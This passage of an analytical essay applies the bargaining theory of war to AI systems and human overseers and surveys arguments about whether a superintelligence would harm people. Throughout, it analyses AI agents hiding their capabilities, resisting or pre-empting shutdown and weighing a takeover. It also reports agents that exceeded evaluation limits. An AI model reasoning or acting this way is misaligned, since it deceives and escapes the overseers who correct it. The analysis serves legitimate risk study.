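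Something like this happened before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were about even if Japan attacked at once. If the Russians put their own chance at 90%, the two estimates would add up to 1.4, and the costs of war would have had to exceed 0.4 to leave room for a deal. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Japan was willing to compromise, but Russia had no reason to believe its boasts, and Japan could not explain its plan of attack without ruining it.

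Two sides can also fight even if they agree on p. Suppose p is 0.6, A's costs are 0.1, and A thinks there is a 70% chance that B's costs are 0.3 and a 30% chance that they are 0.1. A can demand 0.7, which B will accept in either case, or 0.9, which B will accept only if its costs are high. A fight is worth 0.5 to A, so demanding 0.9 gives A an average of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.78. This is better than a certain 0.7, so a rational A will accept a 30% risk of war.

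A could ask B how much it would lose in a war, but B would say it would lose little whether or not this was true. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. German leaders took little notice because they expected bluster from St Petersburg. A side can make its threats more believable by doing something that a bluffer would find too expensive or risky, such as mobilising its army, but these actions can bring war closer.

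In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed that secrets cause a similar problem in trade. Suppose a seller and a buyer each know privately what an object is worth to them, so neither can be sure that a sale would benefit both. If both are free to walk away and nobody subsidises them, no method of bargaining can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more. For example, suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between £0 and £100. Under the best possible method, the two trade only when the buyer's value is at least £25 higher than the seller's, and on average they lose about 16% of the possible gains.

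This does not apply directly to war, because in Fearon's model both sides know that some peaceful split would be better than fighting. If they agree on p and only their costs are secret, a mediator could propose that A get p, and both would gain whatever their costs. They might still fight if one held out for more. If p depends on a secret, such as a hidden weapon, the mediator no longer knows which split to propose.

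A much more intelligent agent would probably be better at detecting a bluff. If A knew B's costs exactly, it would demand 0.9 when they were high and 0.7 when they were low, and B would always give in, so there would be no war. But A would keep everything saved by avoiding war, and B would be no better off than when A was guessing.

People would find the agent much harder to judge. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies the bargaining model to AI with broadly human capabilities, argues that such failures of information are especially likely between AI systems and people. AI capabilities are hard to measure, people can't easily interpret the systems' inner workings, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. An agent would also have a reason to hide its strength, as Japan did, if it expected its overseers to tighten their limits once they knew how capable it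 was. The overseers might then refuse terms they would have accepted had they known its strength.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Hidden information can't explain every war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, cites figures on 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 of which lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. Powell also points out that Britain made repeated concessions to Hitler while it was unsure of his aims, and became less willing to accommodate him as it learned more about them. Its decision to go to war in 1939 therefore didn't come from misjudging how little would satisfy him.

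Two sides that know everything about each other may still fight if neither can rely on the other's promises. Suppose A and B divide a new prize worth 1 in each of eleven periods. If they go to war, the winner takes all the remaining prizes, and each side suffers a one-time loss of 0.1. A has a 60% chance of winning a war fought in the first period and a 95% chance of winning one fought later.

If B fights immediately, it has a 40% chance of winning eleven prizes, so fighting is worth 11 × 0.4 − 0.1, or 4.3. If B waits, A can fight in the second period for an expected 10 × 0.95 − 0.1, or 9.4. A will therefore never accept less than 9.4 of the last ten prizes, which leaves B at most 0.6. Even if A also gives B the whole first prize to keep the peace, B gets at most 1.6, so it does better by attacking at once. This would be true even if war reduced A's payoff by 0.1 in every later period instead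 of once. A could then credibly promise B 0.15 a period, and peace would be worth at most 1 + 10 × 0.15, or 2.5, to B, still less than 4.3.

Both sides would prefer a treaty that gave A 0.6 and B 0.4 in every period. A would get 6.6 in total instead of the 6.5 it can expect from an immediate war, and B would get 4.4 instead of 4.3. But B can work out in advance that once A had become stronger, A could get 9.4 by breaking the treaty and only 6 by keeping it.

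Powell explains such wars by comparing the total that the two sides can secure by force with what there is to divide. B can secure 4.3 now and A can secure 9.4 later, a total of 13.7, but there are only 11 prizes. If A's chance of winning had risen to no more than 0.68, the total would have been at most 11, and A could have offered B enough to avoid war. In general, large and rapid shifts in power are dangerous because the side that is about to become stronger has too little to offer while it is still weak.

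In this model, the side that expects to lose power starts the war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. Fearon stresses that it need not also fear an attack. If an AI system were quickly becoming more capable, its overseers would be in B's position, and they might shut it down while they still could, even if it had done nothing wrong. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to resist or hide its progress.

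A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose each side's costs are again 0.1, and A wins 75% of the time if it attacks first and 45% of the time if B does. A will hold back only if its share under peace is at least 0.75 − 0.1, or 0.65. B will hold back only if A's share is at most 0.45 + 0.1, or 0.55, so no split satisfies both.

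Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has caused many wars by itself. The European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914, although their leaders thought striking first was a great advantage. He thinks such advantages mainly make other problems worse by narrowing the range of bargains that both sides would keep. The advantage of acting first might be larger in a conflict over switching off an AI system, since a shutdown is most likely to work when the system doesn't expect it.

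### Prizes that nobody can divide

A third possible obstacle is that some things are hard to share. The immediate dispute before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, for example, was over which prince should have the Spanish throne, which two candidates could not easily share. Fearon accepts that indivisible stakes could lead to war but finds this explanation less convincing than the others. Most disputes involve several issues, so one side can give way on one of them in return for money or a concession on another. The two sides can also draw lots, as Mafia families reportedly did to allocate building contracts.

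Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If A would win a war over a throne 60% of the time, the sides could instead hold a lottery that gives A a 60% chance. If the throne is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1, the lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 for war. Both should prefer the lottery, but the loser may reject the result and fight. Powell compares this with binding arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a trial only if the loser can't then go to court.

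A peaceful arrangement may still be possible when two sides want something that can't be split, such as final control over whether an AI system keeps running. They could take turns holding control or trade it for something else, though whoever holds it first may not give it up.

### Which of these obstacles intelligence would remove

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks whether artificial general intelligences (AGIs) would avoid conflicts that left all of them worse off. Clifton builds on Fearon's explanations and takes seriously the hope that AGIs could solve both main problems much better than states can. An AGI could copy itself and let another AGI inspect the copy to learn how willing the first was to fight. Copies of both AGIs could also inspect each other and report only what the originals needed to reach a bargain. To make a treaty binding, the AGIs could jointly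 build a successor whose goal was to carry it out.

Clifton gives three reasons why this may not happen. Agents that spend time making themselves easier to inspect may fall behind rivals that don't. Agents may also become able to start a destructive conflict before they can redesign themselves or inspect how another system thinks. And some agents may be so complex that nobody can check that they have revealed everything, or predict what they would do without running simulations that take a lot of computation.

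These methods would also be less useful between an AI and people. A government can't offer a copy of itself for inspection, and people could learn little from a copy of the AI if they didn't understand how it worked. If the AI proposed a successor to enforce the treaty, people would have to check that the successor would keep to it, and a much more intelligent designer could probably hide something from them. People have other ways to commit themselves, such as constitutions and courts, but a much more powerful agent might doubt that these would hold in an emergency.

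Some conflicts would remain even if every agent could make perfectly credible promises. Two drivers who meet in a narrow lane may each have sworn never to reverse. If each made the vow before learning of the other's, both may have acted reasonably and still be stuck. Clifton calls this a problem of incompatible commitments. Agents could reduce the risk by agreeing on a fallback, such as another bargaining procedure to try if their first commitments clash. But each still has to decide what to promise before it knows what others have promised.

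A greater ability to make commitments can even cause harm, because it makes both threats and promises more credible. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists four things that help agents cooperate: understanding one another, communicating, making commitments and building institutions. It warns that some of these abilities are closely related to the ability to coerce. A negotiator who understands what her opponent fears can avoid giving offense, but she can also choose a more effective threat. Clifton adds that a small improvement in the ability to commit might increase losses from conflict, even if a perfect ability would prevent them.

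Intelligence also can't prevent a fight if an agent prefers to fight. A spiteful agent counts the other side's losses as gains, which offset some or all of its own losses. Clifton thinks an agent is unlikely to be completely indifferent to its losses from fighting, but that milder forms of spite could arise in training. If developers repeatedly select the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent can succeed by harming an opponent as well as by improving its own play.

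Conflict would not end even if every developer gave its AI exactly the goals it intended. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that AI agents that faithfully serve different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge, as two loyal lawyers can in a divorce.

### Experiments on intelligence and cooperation

Researchers often study cooperation with a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. With typical payoffs, the game looks like this (A's payoff comes first):

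| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by defecting, and the same is true for B. Two players who care only about their own payoffs will therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 by cooperating.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to make binding agreements to the game. Each player proposes an action, then decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If both commit, they must carry it out, and if either refuses, both are free to do as they like. If both have proposed to cooperate, a player who refuses can't exploit the other, because the other is then free to defect as well, and the player who refused gets 1 instead of 3. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by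 changing its choice alone. Artificial agents that learned to use this mechanism earned more than agents trained with several competing methods.

But both players could already see that mutual cooperation was better than mutual defection. They lacked a way to commit to cooperating, so Zhu and colleagues built one into the rules. Agents in the real world would have to create their own or rely on somebody strong enough to enforce their agreements, through trade contracts or legal rights.

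Repeated interaction can take the place of enforcement. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) describes how players who expect to meet again may cooperate because they fear retaliation. If each round is followed by another with probability d, and each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, the payoffs above make cooperation worth 3/(1 − d) on average. Defecting brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + d/(1 − d) on average. Cooperation is therefore at least as good as defection when d is 0.5 or more.

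Foresight should help people cooperate in repeated games, since they have to weigh an immediate gain against a later loss. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested this in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). They gave people a test of abstract reasoning, separated the higher scorers from the lower, and had each group play repeated games among themselves. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both groups began by cooperating at similar rates. The higher scorers then learned to cooperate nearly all the time, while cooperation among the lower scorers declined.

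The more intelligent players seem to have cooperated more because they understood better when cooperating would benefit them, not simply because they were kinder. When the experimenters made another round less likely, the difference between the groups disappeared. The effect of intelligence was also strongest in games where a player had to give up a short-term gain to avoid a long-term loss.

Experiments with language models have been less encouraging. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado compared models that reason at length before answering to models that don't. In one game, each of four players had 100 points and could keep them or put them into a common pool. The experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally among the players. A player who contributed 100 points therefore got only 50 of them back, but if everybody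 contributed, everybody ended up with 200. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, and its reasoning model o1 only 20%.

The two models differ in more than how long they reason, so this comparison alone doesn't show that reasoning made o1 less cooperative. But Li and Shirado also found that GPT-4o cooperated less when told to reason step by step. A player that meets the others only once and aims to maximize its own points should keep them, and the reasoning models may have been better at working this out. But the rules didn't require players to aim only for their own points, so GPT-4o's generosity was not a mistake if its goal was for the whole group to do well.

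This explanation works less well for repeated games, where foresight should favour cooperation. Li and Shirado found that groups with more reasoning models earned less in repeated play too. Later in 2025, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Models played a repeated game with a common pool and chose whether to join an institution that could reward contributors and punish free riders. Some conventional models kept cooperation high, while reasoning models such as the o1 series struggled to. These were early reasoning models, and later ones may behave differently, but the results count against the idea that better reasoning reliably brings cooperation, even when everyone would gain from it.

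Outside intervention can help agents cooperate. Baumann trained simple learning agents alongside a "planning agent" that could give them extra rewards and punishments. The agents learned to cooperate when the planner was present but to defect when it was absent. In some games they continued to cooperate after he switched the planner off, but in others cooperation was stable only while it kept intervening.

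No player in these experiments can permanently eliminate another, so a player who loses points in one round can retaliate in the next. Neither of Fearon's gunslingers can count on surviving to retaliate, so the prospect of future rounds gives them no reason to trust each other, however far ahead they can think. The more intelligent people in Proto and colleagues' experiment also played against others of similar ability, who were equally able to punish them. An agent much more powerful than its partners might have little to fear from their retaliation.

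## Whether a far more capable agent would have reason to harm people

Optimists expect an agent with little to fear from people to leave them alone, because anything able to overpower humanity would presumably have easier ways to get what it wanted. Kornetzke (2026) makes this argument in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence* while granting the pessimists nearly everything else. He asks why a superintelligence would exterminate people even if it were autonomous, had goals incompatible with ours, and saw people as a threat because they could switch it off.

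Instead of harming people, a far more capable agent could negotiate, deter attacks, make itself indispensable, or change the situation so that its interests no longer conflicted with ours. It could also leave, since Earth is one small planet in a solar system full of energy and unclaimed matter. If it stayed, it might value the living world for the information accumulated over billions of years of evolution, which exists nowhere else that we know of. It could cooperate with us without being fond of us, just as plants and fungi have exchanged nutrients for hundreds of millions of years because both benefit.

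Kornetzke's best point is that pessimists are inconsistent. They imagine the agent inventing technologies that defeat every government, but assume that it will invent nothing that makes the fight unnecessary. If we can't foresee its discoveries, we have no grounds to assume that they will all be useful for conquest.

This refutes anyone who thinks that extinction follows from superior intelligence alone. But optimists still need a premise about the agent's goals, namely that sparing people costs it less than it values sparing them. Let c be what it gives up by sparing people, b what it gets in return (such as trade, or avoiding a costly fight), and v the value it places on their survival for its own sake. It will spare them if

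v + b > c

Kornetzke argues mainly that c would be small. An agent can keep evolutionary information without keeping the living things that carry it, so his point about that information does not necessarily supply v. For example, people still keep the smallpox virus in freezers at two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, but do not want it to spread again.

### A hole in the shell

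Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, disputes the claim that sparing people would take too little of a superintelligence's resources to matter. He imagines superintelligences building a Dyson shell, a hypothetical structure around the Sun that captures all its light. To keep Earth alive, they would have to leave a hole in the shell.

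The hole would be tiny. Earth blocks a disc of area πr², where r is its radius, and sunlight at Earth's distance d from the Sun spreads over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth's share is therefore r²/(4d²). With a radius of 6,400 km and a distance of 150 million km, that is about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, or 4.5 parts in ten billion.

Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he doesn't send $77 to everyone who might like it. Whether he gives the money depends on whether he wants to, and we can infer very little about that from his wealth. Similarly, an agent with no concern for people and nothing to gain from them has v + b = 0, so even a c of less than a billionth of its income is too much.

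The argument also requires the agent to have a use for all the available sunlight, and Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect that it would. If an AI escaped into the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody, its developers would count it as a failure and build another. They earn more from systems that solve harder problems, and training on hard problems rewards persistence. OpenAI's model o1, for example, found another way to get the answer when a fault made a security exercise impossible to complete as intended. The chess program Stockfish tries to keep every pawn, including those it could do without, because a version that gave pawns away once a win was certain would be more complicated to build. Even a lazy agent might decide that building a hard-working successor would take the least effort.

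However, an agent can persist at a task without wanting to do it endlessly. A surgeon may operate for fourteen hours to save a patient without wanting to operate on everyone else. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger if many superintelligences exist, since only one of them has to want all the light. In *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Shapira and the AI entrepreneur Craig Kaplan debate whether peaceful "stoner" AIs could survive beside a "Caesar" that wanted to conquer the universe. They could if they were stronger than Caesar and willing to restrain him, which would require them to care about something beyond their own comfort.

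### How little concern would be enough

If sparing Earth takes so little of an agent's resources, a slight concern for people should be enough to make the agent spare it. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Paul Christiano had already argued that a superintelligence might care about people a little. An agent that used one billionth of its energy for what people need would give them about twice as much as Earth gets from sunlight.

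Arnault is an awkward example for Yudkowsky. One reader put his gifts to charity at around $100 million, or about 0.06% of $170 billion, a fraction more than a million times larger than Earth's share of the Sun's light. Another reader added that people would be asking to keep something they already had, and that Arnault might well grant such a request. Yudkowsky answers that he chose Arnault only to show that a powerful mind won't give up even small amounts for a goal it has no interest in. He agrees that concern for people would save them. If the agent had any such concern, the solar system wouldn't need to be large for it to spare them. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, and Earth receives about 200,000 times as much from the Sun.

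Both sides agree that the answer depends on v, how much the agent cares about people, and that v could be very small. Language models give some hope, since models trained on human writing seem to acquire something like human concerns. But a slight concern might fail to protect us, for several reasons.

An agent that already had the rest of the solar system would lose little by sparing Earth, but at first all its factories would be on Earth. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. If that doubled between 12 and 13 times, industry would release as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun. The temperature at which the planet radiates would then rise by a factor of 2<sup>1/4</sup>, from about 255 to 303 kelvin, or by 48°C. An agent that wanted to grow quickly would have to slow down or move its factories into space long before that. An agent willing to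 give up only a billionth of its income to keep the planet habitable would not do so if it meant giving up half its growth for ten years.

The cost of keeping each person alive could also rise. One reader imagines an AI willing to pay a dollar for a person's survival. That would be enough while air and food are readily available, but too little if other AIs were taking Earth apart for materials and people needed places in an artificial habitat.

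The agent's concern might also be for something slightly different from people as they are. Other things being equal, it might prefer a world with one more happy human in it, but it might like a world much better if it were full of chips that imitate some part of a human brain. Or it might keep people as pets, as a child who loves frogs may keep one in a jar. Several readers argued about how bad that would be, and one held that it is better to be a happy pet than to be dead. Another thought that anyone who takes comfort in an AI's slight concern should also mention that it could lead to outcomes worse than death.

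### Trade and the price of staying alive

People could also survive by being useful, which would raise b. The essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of Ethiopian wolves, which walk among young gelada monkeys without attacking them, although the monkeys would be easy prey. Zoologists suspect that the wolves find more rodents when the monkeys are around, and that the monkeys gain protection from other predators. The essay adds that such arrangements can arise even between very unequal species, such as bees and humans.

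Economists have a more general reason to expect trade between unequal partners. Suppose an AI is better than a person at both writing reports and sewing shirts.

| | Reports per hour | Shirts per hour | Reports given up for each shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI gives up ten reports whenever it stops to sew a shirt, while the person gives up only one. If they trade at five reports per shirt, she gets five reports for an hour of sewing, instead of the one she could have written in that time. The AI gets a shirt for five reports instead of ten. Both gain, although the AI is better at both tasks. This is the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in the nineteenth century.

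The law shows that both sides do better with trade, but not that she can live on what she earns. The AI will never pay more than ten reports for a shirt, because it could sew one itself for that. If her food, warmth and living space cost the equivalent of twelve reports for every hour she works, she can't survive on any wage the AI would agree to. As Yudkowsky puts it, the arithmetic assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist. Horses could still do some useful work after cars arrived, but that work no longer paid for their hay. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960.

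Her wage could also fall. The AI gives up ten reports to make a shirt only because its hours are scarce. If it could cheaply build another machine to do the sewing, a shirt would use only that machine's power and wear, perhaps the equivalent of two reports, and the AI would pay her no more than that. It might also want the field that grows her food for solar panels, which would make her food more expensive. But if computing power stays scarce, human wages could last a long time. People would also keep some jobs in which the customer wants a human being, such as a priest or a footballer, but most of those customers would be people, who would need an income themselves.

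Unlike horses, people own land, houses and shares, and the income from these could support them even if nobody wanted their work. This would require the agent to respect their ownership, and history gives reason to doubt that it would. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans did not find it more profitable to trade with Native Americans than to take their land.

Even an agent that respected the law might soon end up with most of the property. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asks how we could run a society in which dogs had property rights. It would be hard to confirm that a dog had understood a sale, and the dog would soon lose everything to somebody cleverer. The reader expects that AI systems would quickly cheat people out of everything, and suggests giving people a basic income so that their losses wouldn't be permanent, though the agent would have to agree to pay it.

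### Rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and AI systems with conflicting goals would by default be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting means trying to disempower or destroy the other side. To make peace benefit both sides, they propose giving AI systems the basic private-law rights that companies have: to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. They think a mere right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little good.

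The rights are meant to create a stream of small trades that a fight would end. Suppose trade with people is worth 3 a year to an AI, starting now, and it values each year's gains at 95% of the previous year's. The stream is then worth 3/(1 − 0.95), or 60. If the AI would gain only 40 from attacking, net of its losses, it does better to keep the peace. It would also have a lawful way to pay for computers, so it would have less reason to take anyone else's.

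The calculation depends on people having something to sell. If the AI became so capable that trade with them was worth only 1 a year, the whole stream of trade would be worth 20 and attacking would be the better option. Salib and Goldstein write about systems of roughly human ability, and their proposal looks plausible for those. For a superintelligence, the gains from trade might shrink while its chance of winning a fight rose.

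There is also a commitment problem, because an AI has to trust people not to repeal its rights once they feel threatened, and people have to trust it not to ignore their courts once it is strong enough. The rights could help it reach that strength sooner, since an AI that can own property can grow rich and buy more computers. People who foresaw this might refuse to grant the rights, or try to withdraw them while they still could.

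Another possible reward for sparing people is a good reputation. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggests that a superintelligence might one day meet others like it and want them to trust it. Killing its makers would look bad, while sparing them would take few resources and show that it is loyal to its partners. Another reader replies that people are a type of rock to a superintelligence, so destroying them would not give it a reputation for treachery.

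### Do most goals lead to power?

An agent could be indifferent to people and still never get in their way. The usual reason for expecting that it would is instrumental convergence, the idea that the best plans for most simple goals share certain kinds of steps. Steve Omohundro defended this idea in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. The proposed shared steps include surviving, acquiring resources, getting better information and preserving the agent's final goals. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* considers superintelligences that want to make paperclips, make diamonds or just keep a single button pressed. Even the one that only wants to keep the button pressed would want to stop anyone from shutting it down.

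In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) works out how much of this can be proved. He defines power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about or make more likely. He represents complete ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing them at random, with every outcome equally likely to be the agent's favourite.

Suppose an agent chooses between a position that leads only to outcome A and one that lets it pick A or B later. Half of all agents with random preferences prefer B, so they choose the second position. The other half get A either way, and if they toss a coin, half of them choose the second position too. So three-quarters choose the position with more power. Survival and information usually add options without removing any, since an agent that survives can still do nothing and one that learns something can still ignore it. If a position lets an agent improve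 its prospects whatever it wants, as extra money roughly does, practically every agent with random preferences will prefer it.

Most real choices open some options and close others, and in those cases the argument often gives no answer. Tarsney proves this with an example, shown here with ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent may rule out any one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely. In the other, it may choose one outcome to have a probability of 3/12, and the other nine then have 1/12 each.

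| Agent | Value of striking one out | Value of picking a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (one outcome worth 0, the rest worth 1) | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, the rest worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the first position and the hard-to-please agent prefers the second. Unless we know which kind of agent we face, we can't tell which position it would see as more powerful. Tarsney concludes that the claim about power is partly true but may be of little use for making predictions. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Such power serves nearly any goal at least as well as nearly any other position would.

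An agent deciding whether to try to take over has to consider what it already has. Suppose it values total success at 1 and failure at 0. If it expects 0.3 from obeying human rules, it will attempt a takeover as long as the chance of failure is below 70%. If it expects 0.95, it will do so only if that chance is below 5%. Overseers could therefore make a takeover less tempting by giving the agent more of what it wants. But a more capable agent would also be less likely to fail, so they would have to keep improving the offer as its abilities grew. For example, an agent with a 1% chance of failure would turn down any offer worth less than 0.99.

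An agent can have power over outcomes without having power over people. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. He thinks that when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's gain in power is at least partly another's loss. An agent whose overseers want to be able to stop it is in this situation.

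### From useful to catastrophic

Other philosophers think even less of the argument holds. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also gives agents random desires, and finds that rational choice favours leaving less to chance and preserving one's present desires. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but doubts that this would lead an agent to disempower humanity. Doing so might close off options, for example by leaving the agent fewer others to interact with.

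In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler reject one of the items that Gallow accepts, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. A woman who stops wanting to be a doctor isn't irrational for skipping her medical exams, because she no longer has the goal they would serve. This is a fair point about what rationality forbids, but an agent can still have a reason to avoid such a change beforehand, as Gandhi would if offered a pill that would make him want to kill.

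Thorstad divides instrumental convergence into three claims. The weakest is that certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would actually pursue them. Pessimists need the strongest claim, that many agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad is sure that money would help with his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that even the weakest claim needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, such as raising the probability of achieving it.

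Thorstad is right that these are separate claims and that writers often slide from one to the next. But he keeps out of the bank because he has scruples, which amount to a positive v. His example shows that the pessimists also have to argue that the agent would have too few scruples or none. It doesn't suggest that an agent without scruples would hold back.

Thorstad thinks they haven't done so. He accepts that training can go wrong, and gives several examples. One agent learned to harvest trees as fast as it could where they were plentiful, then destroyed the forest when it moved somewhere with fewer. Another, rewarded for having as few dry tomatoes in view as possible, put a bucket over its head. Thorstad attributes such failures largely to the simplicity of the systems. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and whether it would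 give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

That answer shows that GPT-4o could recognise a bad plan, which a crude reward-seeker could not do, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do with power. Betley and colleagues also found that training the model on flawed code easily undid its good judgement in conversation.

Some researchers have tried to prove that agents would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem of this kind in 2021. It covers worlds in which an agent moves between states and earns a reward in each. In one small example, the agent can enter either of two rooms or shut down permanently. Shutting down leads to a single state, while each room contains several. Of all the possible ways to arrange the rewards among the states, most make entering a room better than shutting down, so agents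 would tend to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad replies by adding a "Dreamland" to this world, a large network of harmless states that the agent cannot leave once it enters. In each state, the agent might count sheep. Because Dreamland contains more states than either room, the theorem now implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going there. If that prediction is good, developers have an easy way to make an AI harmless. But if a sensible agent wouldn't care how many kinds of sheep-counting were available, the prediction is bad and counting states is a poor guide to what agents want. Thorstad leans towards the second view.

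The reply succeeds against the counting argument, but not against the older argument that an agent sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off. That reason holds however many ways there are to be off. Whether the agent acts on it depends on what else it cares about, and Thorstad is right that shuffling rewards tells us little about that.

Evidence from real systems now supports the idea that agents sometimes pursue means that are useful for many goals. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had exceeded their limits during an evaluation. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in an interview that the agents had put effort into capabilities that might be useful later, without a specific plan for using them. This fits Thorstad's second claim but doesn't establish the third, since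 the agents were pursuing a narrow task and not control over humanity.

### Four ways to come to harm

An agent might harm people because it wanted to, because it wanted what they had, because it feared they would stop it, or unintentionally, while pursuing something else. Greater ability affects each of these dangers differently.

Hostility is the motive for harm that we have least reason to expect, though films show it most often. Rafizadeh, in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, argues that we project our own appetite for status and dominance onto machines that never lived through the scarcity and tribal conflict that shaped us. Competitive training might still produce milder forms of spite. Greater ability wouldn't make a hostile agent less hostile, and would give it more ways to do harm. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues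 that the story becomes much more plausible if we replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity", since AI could help against asteroids or new viruses. Greater ability does make rescue more feasible, but it doesn't give an agent a motive to save people or to kill them.

Some side effects should become rarer with a superintelligence, because it would foresee far more of what its actions would do. Many of the worst things that people have done to their surroundings, such as putting lead in petrol, continued partly because too few people understood the damage. If a superintelligence cared about people even slightly, it would often find a harmless way to do the same thing. But foresight wouldn't protect people from an agent that didn't care about them, just as a builder who knows there is an ants' nest under the site still pours the concrete. Such an agent's greater capability would also let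 it do more damage.

Kornetzke's argument is strongest on competition for resources. A more capable agent can find substitutes, use materials more efficiently and reach places where nobody lives, so it needs any particular field or river less. But it also finds more uses for things and builds on a larger scale. Whether it wants the field depends on whether its goals have a limit. An agent that wanted only a million paperclips, for example, could probably buy the wire it needed.

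An agent's reason to fear being stopped may first grow with its ability and then shrink. A weak agent can't do much about its overseers. A somewhat stronger one might be able to defeat them but could still lose if they acted first, so it has the most reason to attack early or hide. An agent far more capable than its overseers could ignore their attempts to switch it off, so it would have less reason to do either.

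Even then, people might still build another superintelligence with different goals, and it could be a serious rival to the first. The first would have a strong reason to prevent this, whatever it thought of us. It could do so without killing anybody, by taking control of the factories that make advanced chips and watching every large computer, while leaving people otherwise free to live as they liked. This might well take a very capable agent the least effort, and Kornetzke could count it as a peaceful solution, but people would have lost the power to decide what happened next.
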